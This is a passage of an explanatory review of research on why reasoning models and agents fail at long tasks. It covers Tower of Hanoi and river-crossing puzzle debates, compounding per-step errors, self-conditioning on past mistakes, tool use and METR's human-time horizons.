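As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer traces. The traces became shorter again near the size at which accuracy reached zero, although the models were far below the token limit. Trace length fell most in OpenAI's o3-mini and less in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental limit in how these models scale their reasoning. Training may offer a simpler explanation, which the study did not test. A model like DeepSeek-R1 learns nothing about correctness from problems it always fails, so it doesn't learn to persist on them.

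The most debated finding was that the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when Shojaee and colleagues put the standard recursive procedure for Hanoi in the prompt. The procedure is to move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, then move the smaller ones on top of it. Not knowing how to solve the puzzle was therefore probably not the main problem.

The revised paper reports the same result for Checker Jumping, but the procedure supplied for that puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has a long search to do, so this result is weaker evidence about mechanical execution than the one for Hanoi.

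### Output length and abbreviated answers

Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Lawsen worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. Their first version argued that the Hanoi answers did not fit within the token limit, because their length grew with the square of the number of moves:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2ᴺ − 1)²

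They concluded that the limit allowed at most seven or eight disks, close to where the models collapsed. But the formula gives about 81,000 tokens for seven disks and 325,000 for eight, so neither would fit within the limit. R1 nevertheless solved some eight-disk puzzles. The formula would apply if a model had to repeat its whole list after every move, which the prompt did not ask for.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated about eight tokens per move, which gives much shorter answers.

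| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 |

By this estimate, a 13-disk solution cannot fit into 64,000 tokens. A 12-disk solution may not fit either, because the prompt required models to write out any candidate solution in full in the trace, and writing the move list once in the trace and again in the answer would take 65,520 tokens. But solutions for eight or nine disks, where R1 collapsed, fit easily within the limit. Khan and colleagues treat 13 disks as matching the reported collapse, but that figure is several disks too high.

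In the revised Comment, Lawsen admits the error in the formula, moves the limit to 12 or 13 disks and accepts that the collapse comes earlier. He now puts more weight on models shortening their answers. In one published example, a model broke off a Hanoi solution with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The simulator counts such an answer as a failure, but a user can see that it is incomplete. An illegal move in the middle of a full list is harder to spot.

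Abbreviation probably explains some failures, but it can't easily explain all of them. The revised paper analyses only responses in the requested format, which should exclude many abbreviated ones. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255, when the list of moves was still short.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. No single answer was long enough to need abbreviating, but in ten trials per size, the model still failed at about eight disks and above.

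This procedure also makes the task harder in one way, because a model that receives a half-finished puzzle has to work out which part of the plan comes next, while a model that writes a continuous list can follow the list's pattern. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns, the copies made mostly legal moves but, starting at only four disks, went back and forth without finishing. The experiment therefore rules out output length as the sole cause of failure, but it doesn't show that the same weakness caused the failures in the Apple study.

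### River crossings with no solution

Opus and Lawsen also found a clear mistake in the first version of the Apple paper, which counted models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats. The revised paper stops at five pairs. The correction doesn't change the main result for this puzzle, because Claude had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

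Opus and Lawsen claim that models received zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. That may have happened, but an answer of "impossible" is weak evidence that a model recognised an impossible puzzle. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini solvable versions without access to code, including five pairs with three seats. The model found no valid solution in any non-trivial case, and several times confidently declared the puzzle logically impossible. That answer would have been correct for six pairs, and a user has no simple way to tell the two cases apart.

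Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment using only solvable versions, with two to 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two seats, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with two seats and three pairs. With four seats, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across. The hardest versions had three seats and either four or five pairs, five being the most that can cross with three seats.

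The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the rule is never broken, and 197 crossings are enough for 100 pairs. The model only has to find this pattern and repeat it. Four or five pairs with three seats need far fewer crossings, but the solver has to split pairs up and find an order that never breaks the rule.

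### Counting moves and judging difficulty

Opus and Lawsen argue that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule determines each of them, while River Crossing needs few moves but requires a search to find them. This would explain how Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi and fail after four in River Crossing.

Shojaee and colleagues accept that move counts don't predict accuracy across puzzles, and say they use size mainly to track a model's accuracy within one puzzle. They doubt that search explains the difference between puzzles, because an 11-move River Crossing has far fewer possible sequences to search than a 255-move Hanoi. They suspect the reason is that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web, while Hanoi solutions are common. But their comparison of search spaces doesn't matter if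 solving Hanoi requires no search. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model that has seen many solutions to a puzzle needs less search. Neither side tested how much training examples matter.

Scoring by the full list of moves also gives a model that makes one mistake in 255 moves the same zero as a model that produces nonsense from the start. Khan and colleagues objected that even a very small error rate per move makes a long perfect list unlikely, and that the Apple paper did not compare its results with what such an error rate would produce. In Hanoi, models sometimes made their first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If every move carried the same risk of error, a larger puzzle would not make the first error come earlier. Models without thinking also sometimes got further than their reasoning counterparts on puzzles that neither could finish.

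In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues try to rule out random sampling as a source of error by running R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and at four blocks instead of 30. They conclude that random sampling does not cause the collapse. But at temperature zero, repeated runs on the same puzzle should give practically the same answer, so each size amounts to one attempt, and a single mistake in it looks like a collapse. A model can also make mistakes in long lists even when its choice of tokens is not random.

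*LEAD* (March 2026) gives models the optimal strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and makes them write the resulting position after every move. This scoring is more informative because researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but wrote the resulting position incorrectly.

### What each side changed and kept

| Subject | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
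| Apple paper: Hanoi | Included more than 12 disks | At most 12 disks |
| Apple paper: River Crossing | Included unsolvable sizes | At most five pairs |
| Apple paper: supplied procedure | Hanoi only | Hanoi and Checker Jumping |
| Apple paper: randomness | Ordinary sampling only | Adds R1 at temperature zero |
| Comment: largest Hanoi that fits | Seven or eight disks | 12 or 13 disks |
| Comment: cause of the early Hanoi failures | Mainly the token limit | Mainly abbreviation |

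Shojaee and colleagues kept their findings on the three regimes, the collapse, the shorter traces near it and the supplied procedure, as well as the rule against running code. Lawsen kept the objections about unsolvable puzzles and move counts, and a small experiment in which models wrote a short program for Hanoi with 15 disks instead of listing the moves. Several models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

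The program experiment contradicts the Apple findings less than it seems to. A recursive Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing one shows that a model knows the method. The Apple experiment that supplied the procedure shows that knowing the method isn't enough to write out hundreds of moves correctly. The two sides mainly disagree about whether failing to carry out a known procedure should count as a failure of reasoning, though a user who needs the list of moves gets a wrong one either way.

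### Searching ahead in a graph

Hanoi makes it hard to separate complexity from length, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task whose solution grows much more slowly. The model receives a list of one-way connections between numbered points and must find a path from one point to another.

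Suppose the task is to get from 5 to 6, and connections lead from 5 to 4, from 5 to 3, from 4 to 1 and from 3 to 6. The first step can go to 4 or to 3, so there are two branches. Choosing the right one requires looking two steps ahead to see that 3 leads to 6 and 4 doesn't, so the problem has a "lookahead" of 2. Rameshkumar and colleagues varied the lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of branches from 2 to 16, with ten problems for each combination.

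On the hardest part of an older benchmark of this kind, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96%, but the researchers calculated that its problems have an average lookahead of less than 2. On the new problems, accuracy fell abruptly, mostly at a lookahead between 100 and 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary models did. The larger o3, which the researchers tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths with two branches and none with more.

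R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits, and their responses tended to get shorter as the lookahead increased. The fall in effort near collapse therefore also occurs outside Apple's puzzles. When Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the connections into statements such as "if someone is imuack then they are detmi" and asked only for the next step of a proof, the collapse came even earlier, at a lookahead of around 16 to 32. This task didn't require a long list of moves, so a tendency to cut long answers short can't explain these failures.

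The most revealing test used a single unbranched chain of points, so the model only had to find the next connection at each step. Accuracy still fell on long chains when the connections were listed in random order, but all models were almost perfect when they were listed in the order of the path. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models fail because of their reasoning ability, not the token limit. A narrower explanation is that models fail to find the right item in a long, disordered list, and R1's traces support this. In 15 of 20 cases in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a connection in the prompt and then reasoned consistently from that mistake.

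Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the complexity of real material. In several large real-world graphs, a lookahead of 100 is at about the 99th percentile, so collapse would affect few randomly chosen queries. It could affect a larger share of mathematical proofs. The paper uses the number of lines in a proof as a stand-in for lookahead. The median is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32, so between a quarter and a half of the proofs are longer than the length at which models collapsed on artificial proofs. However, lines of a proof are only loosely comparable to steps of a search, and users don't choose their questions at random.

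### The same puzzles in 2026, with and without code

Newer models still showed this collapse. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact sizes at which accuracy falls are probably out of date.

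Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model was really reasoning algorithmically and to collapse abruptly if it was matching patterns. Results on the Tower of Hanoi can't distinguish the two, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and even a small, constant risk of error per move then makes accuracy fall steeply. They also define the threshold as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, so any declining curve has one, however smooth.

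*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) avoids the doubling by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and asking only for the first few moves, then for more and more. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves rose. The paper attributes this to small random errors accumulating.

Models' results change considerably when they can run code. In tests by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, both used Python to solve River Crossing with up to five pairs and three seats, typically by writing a program that searched all possible positions. With 20 pairs and four seats, an exhaustive search was no longer practical. GPT-4o devised a plausible rule, ran it and presented a complete but invalid solution. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched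 to moving whole pairs. The tests are a handful of recorded conversations, so they can't provide success rates.

The benefit seems to come from running the program rather than from having written it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two small reasoning models first used code to solve a different kind of task at a depth setting of 31. The researchers then left the program and its output in the conversation but disabled further execution. At a depth of 32, the larger model was right 0.4% of the time and the smaller one at most 0.2%, even with three chances to revise. With execution available, the larger model often solved the task at a depth of 127 with a single run.

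### Whether a user could see the collapse coming

A user can expect a model working without code to fail once a puzzle is large enough, but can't predict the size at which it will fail. R1's accuracy fell to zero at nine disks in one puzzle and at 30 blocks in another. Two reasoning models released within weeks of each other got different results on a river crossing with three pairs. Just reordering a list turned frequent failures into near-perfect accuracy. Someone with many similar problems can find the collapse point by testing a range of sizes, but the result holds only for that model, prompt and type of problem.

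Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles, so any comparison with human difficulty is a matter of judgement. River Crossing gives some reason to think that models and people struggle with the same cases. Many people would probably fail with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, but most could manage 100 pairs with four seats once they saw the trick. In Tower of Hanoi, a patient person who knows the rule can move eight real disks because the pegs show the current position, but many would make mistakes if they had to write down the 255 moves without looking at the disks.

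Blocks World shows the clearest mismatch between model errors and human-perceived difficulty. R1 failed more than half the time on a four-block puzzle that takes seven moves, which few people would find hard. The puzzle was well below the size at which accuracy collapsed, so a user would have had little reason to check the answer.

A wrong solution may also look finished. In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model without reasoning made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, continued for another 40 steps and wrote that all the disks were on the final peg. Anyone who knew that seven disks need at least 127 moves could reject the answer on its length alone. Other readers would have to follow the moves to step 23 or run them through a simulator.

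## Long mechanical work compared with conceptual difficulty

Writing out the moves of a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle is mechanical work. It takes no insight once you know the rule, but every one of the many simple steps has to be right. People tend to call such work tedious rather than hard, and would probably expect a model that solves competition mathematics to manage it. But over a thousand steps, a tiny chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of at least one error.

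### How small risks add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its steps are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. The chance that it completes n steps without an error is then p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of success = pⁿ

To find the length at which this chance has fallen to s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

The table applies both formulas to a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves.

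| Accuracy per move | Chance that all 1,023 moves are right | Moves until success falls to 50% | Moves until success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy per move is hardly noticeable on a test of single moves, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. When accuracy is near perfect, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per move, so halving the error rate doubles the length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

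Under the formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move would solve Hanoi with eight disks 77% of the time, but with twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Real models depart from the formula because their accuracy can change along the way and they sometimes catch their own mistakes.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models both the knowledge and the plan that the task required. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words, given one per turn. In each turn, the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. For example, if the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

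The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning traces. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which doesn't fit an almost perfect first turn. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, and found that this accuracy fell over time.

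Neither half of the step was difficult on its own, since the models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up words or only added two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they added given numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Around a tenth of responses broke the required format, and Sinha and colleagues counted these as errors, so some failures had nothing to do with arithmetic.

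How long a model can do repetitive work before failing also depends on what each step involves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a written counter that only goes up by one, and they kept the counter reliably where models had failed on the running sum.

### How past mistakes cause new ones

Accuracy per turn could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any decline must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes also lower it.

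Sinha and colleagues found both effects. The first largely disappeared in larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they still got worse as the history contained more errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects in long written answers, also by controlling how much of the earlier text was correct.

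Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the model's history contains no mistakes before then. The chance of finishing a task without a mistake therefore depends only on how accurate the model is when its history is free of mistakes. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, because one mistake can lead to many more.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The experiment also deleted earlier reasoning traces from the conversation, and the new traces didn't refer back to previous totals. A model that doesn't use its previous totals presumably has to add up the whole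 list again, so it may avoid the effect by doing much more work per turn.

Other measures were less effective. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps were still affected by past errors. Telling models to recheck their total in every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but accuracy dropped sharply once the checks filled up the context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns did help, but this works only if the latest total contains everything needed for the next step.

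Reasoning doesn't seem to protect models from every kind of past mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models and saw performance drop by 10% to 20% across eight reasoning tasks. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself fully removed the effect. The two studies may differ because a failed solution contains a wrong method that a model can follow, whereas a wrong total is just a number.

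Earlier wrong answers in a conversation make a model's failures harder to predict from the problem alone. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on each problem with and without them. For GPT-4.1 on spatial puzzles, the correlation was only 0.13, so a user who has seen it solve a puzzle in a fresh conversation can't assume it will still solve that puzzle after two wrong answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

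### How far reasoning extends the run

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list the models could sum with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tested managed more than six words. The reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table gives the error rate the formula would require for each result.

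| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

These figures are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 50 lists per frontier model, and developers have since released stronger models. Sums are also easier because the order of the words doesn't matter, so a model can add them in groups and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where order does matter. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

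### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, are much less optimistic about reasoning. In their main task, a model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and under 10% beyond depth 50. For each of the twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% at a depth between 19 and 31, and Guo and colleagues call this point the deterministic horizon.

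They propose that the risk of error grows with every step. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, it is

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

which gives 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. Adding up these risks, the chance of an error-free run of d steps is at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

In this case, reliability falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant risk of 2% per step. A user who needs 95% reliability is limited to two steps.

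Guo and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. They argue that as the trace gets longer, attention spreads over more of it and picks out the current state less sharply. Their calculations show that attention has far more total capacity than the task requires, so their claim is about how well the model retrieves information at each step. They measured attention becoming more spread out, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a change they did not measure, so the cause of the decline is less well established than the decline itself.

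The two accounts differ most clearly when a model has made no errors so far. If self-conditioning is the main problem, a large model should stay accurate in this case. If attention gets worse with depth, its accuracy should decline anyway, and GPT-4o's fitted values imply an error rate of 12% at step 100. Sinha and colleagues found almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 in their largest models, which favours their account for running sums. But those models reported the total in every turn, so they always had a recent copy of it. Also, Guo and colleagues estimated their error rates from overall accuracy, not from steps with no earlier errors.

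They also differ on whether reasoning training should help. DeepSeek-R1 could sum more than 100 numbers, but its horizon on the swapping puzzles was only 29, about the same as the 28 of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe the resulting horizons as lower bounds. R1's horizon of 29 clearly doesn't apply to every kind of step, because R1 solved some of Apple's eight-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 255 moves.

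To test for an architectural limit, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length. Accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps rose by only 0.9 percentage points, while they thought a rival explanation would predict a rise of at least five. This is weak evidence that no training could help, because the experiment only trained one small model to imitate solutions. It didn't include reinforcement learning, which Sinha and colleagues suspect is what matters. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives an exponential decline even for tasks without any choices, but he assumes the steady loss of information that produces it.

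### Planning errors and execution errors

The swapping puzzles do not give the model a plan, so not every failure is a mistake in execution. Guo and colleagues attribute 62% of failures to misplaced items or wrongly applied swaps, and another 32% to the model stopping too early or getting stuck in a loop. Planning and execution are even harder to separate for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line.

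Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. They made tasks longer by adding subtasks and tracked where the models began to fail. Success rates fell sharply after a few added subtasks on websites, held up longer in databases and operating systems, and dropped steeply almost at once for simulated robots. They conclude that planning and memory problems account for a substantial part of the failures, and that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix them.

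Their "planning error" category is broad, however. It includes an agent that has to find the answer with the most votes but leaves the page sorted by date. The agent may well have had a sound plan and missed a single action. Counting such cases as execution errors changes the balance between planning and execution errors. The labels also come from a language model, and the researchers checked them against a person's labels on 40 failed runs.

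*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified a larger number of individual mistakes, 6,967, and suggests the opposite. It also recorded whether each mistake was original or followed from an earlier one.

| Kind of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Original faults within this kind | Approximate number of original faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and execution | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
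| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |

Execution mistakes outnumber planning mistakes by almost two to one overall, but by only about 1.4 to one when only original errors are counted. Many visible slips therefore result from an earlier error, which could have been a planning error.

In long data analyses, agents often fail because of results they carry forward from earlier steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to memory errors, using the wrong version of the data, or cascades. Cascades were the largest of the three groups. In a cascade, the current step is correct but builds on a wrong earlier result, so a user who inspects only that step would find nothing wrong.

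Self-conditioning may also occur in agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures by hand and judged that roughly 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. They counted cases in which an agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed, but an agent can also repeat itself because it has no better plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes such a case, in which agents that choose one step at a time make short-sighted choices early and rarely recover, even when the environment is completely predictable. Comparing whole sequences of future steps before acting helped them stay on course and recover.

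Agent failures therefore have more than one cause. Execution slips are probably more frequent, but planning mistakes are more likely to be the initial error. A reviewer can find a bad plan more easily because a plan takes only a few minutes to read, whereas a slip can be anywhere in hundreds of actions.

### Tedious work and human difficulty

Sinha and colleagues say that people usually improve at a task with practice, whereas the models got worse. They cite no measurement of this improvement, and neither they nor Guo and colleagues tested people on the same tasks. People do get faster at repetitive work, but they also get bored, lose their place and miscopy numbers.

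The formula applies to people too. Someone who slips once in 200 moves and never notices would complete a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle only 0.6% of the time. Anyone who completes it must slip less often or notice mistakes and undo them.

A person would need about six hours to do 2,176 additions at ten seconds each. If they slipped once in every 200 additions, they would almost certainly get the total wrong, while GPT-5 got such sums right about 80% of the time. Both are more likely to fail on longer lists, so model failures follow human difficulty fairly well when difficulty is measured by error rate or time, and researchers even apply the formula to human minutes instead of steps. The match is poor when difficulty is measured by how hard the task looks.

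Users are likely to judge a task by how hard it looks. If a model can add two numbers, most people will assume it can add a thousand, particularly since ordinary software does this without error. Spot checks wouldn't help much. If one of the 1,023 moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it about 2% of the time. Checking the end result is often more effective, since a mistake in a running sum stays in every later total unless another mistake cancels it.

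### When code removes the failure

Ordinary programs do mechanical work well, so the obvious remedy is to let the model hand it to one. Guo and colleagues gave models access to an exact solver for the swapping puzzles. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. Telling the models the right number of swaps instead added less than seven percentage points, and encouraging them to reason for longer added about one.

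The solver doesn't make mistakes, so the remaining failures (6% to 24%) come from errors in using it, such as formatting the request wrongly or copying the result incorrectly. Smaller models made these errors more often. Even with the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest. Guo and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit on what tools can add, because few real tasks have a perfect solver.

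A tool helps most when an exact rule covers the whole job and the model can hand it over in one request. If the model has to call a tool hundreds of times, keeping track of the calls becomes mechanical work too. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones, and presents the result as evidence that errors need not compound as badly as the formula suggests. Repeating basic operations and comparing the answers improved reliability. However, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the model sometimes lost track of the round number because it didn't write it down.

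Researchers can also make long work more reliable without a solver if they split it into pieces. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Under the formula, even a 50% chance of success would require a per-move error rate below about 1 in 1.5 million. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call, discarded responses that showed signs of trouble, and had the model answer repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead.

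An invented case shows why such voting is so effective. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. If k is the required lead, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (0.99 / 0.01)ᵏ)

With a lead of four votes, this is about 1 in 96 million, and the chance of completing all the moves is about 99%. But voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. In the running-sum experiments, a majority vote improved Gemma 3 only slightly, possibly because its samples often shared the same mistake.

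Dividing the work into steps also protects each step from earlier errors. In *LEAD*, isolating the steps from one another improved reliability more than shortening the context did. But someone must know beforehand how to divide the task and what information each step needs. That is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but much harder for a software project whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones reveal.

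Asking the model to check its own work is a less dependable remedy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, cites findings that correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which this kind of correction is especially bad at fixing. If so, the mistakes that remain in stronger models will be harder for them to find.

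Many long tasks also contain steps that no program can do, such as deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint. A program can still call the model once for each letter and count the results. A wrong decision about one letter then doesn't affect the next, so the errors don't compound. At 99% accuracy, the model would mislabel about ten letters in a thousand, which is tolerable in a survey of customers' opinions but not if each label decides whether someone gets a refund.

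## Human completion time as a predictor of agent success

Most tasks that people give to agents, such as finding a bug in an unfamiliar program, don't have a definite number of steps the way a running sum does. Researchers therefore often measure these tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, bases its widely cited estimates of AI progress on this measure. If human time predicts where agents fail, users can leave short tasks to the agent and check its work on long ones.

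### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's suite of 228 tasks, released in January 2026, consists broadly of software engineering work. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR turns these tasks into a measure of capability:

1. Software engineers, typically about four per task, attempt the task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after 30 minutes and two hours give a human time of one hour.
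2. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's value instead.
3. Each agent attempts the tasks several times, and the same program scores its results. The time the agent takes doesn't count.
4. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures.

The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

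S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply success declines as human time increases. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 2ᵇ, so the odds halve when b = 1.

Human completion time here is based only on successful attempts, so it does not measure how often people fail. A task that half the engineers fail gets the same time as one they all solve, if the successful attempts take equally long.

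### Reading the curve at the short end

To find the human time at which the predicted success rate is s, set S(t) = s and solve for t:

t = h × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/b)

For s = 80%, the fraction (1 − s)/s is 1/4. The 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is therefore 4^(−1/b), so the two horizons determine b.

On its original suite of 170 tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.093, so b is about 0.58. This gives a fitted chance of success of about 91% on a five-minute task. The fitted chance reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less.

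These figures come from a fitted curve with only two adjustable parameters to cover tasks from a few seconds to many hours. The model's results on hour-long tasks help determine b, and so affect the curve's value at five minutes. The figures therefore don't rule out a safe region, although direct observations of the same values would, for any practical purpose.

Such a reading is fragile, as the estimates for GPT-5 show. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, relayed METR's estimates of GPT-5's time horizons, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply b ≈ 0.81 and a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task. GPT-5 would thus be more reliable than Opus 4.5 on short tasks, although its 50% horizon is less than half as long. That could be true, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted GPT-5's runs on the same suite with somewhat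 different choices and got b = 1.11. Nguyen and Fithian also confirm an earlier METR finding that a single b shared by all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate b for each. The difference between the two models at five minutes is probably mostly noise.

### How closely difficulty follows human time

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems. They used the pattern of successes and failures to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then compared this difficulty with human completion time without assuming a linear relationship. Human time predicts AI difficulty well over the whole suite, but the relationship is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes.

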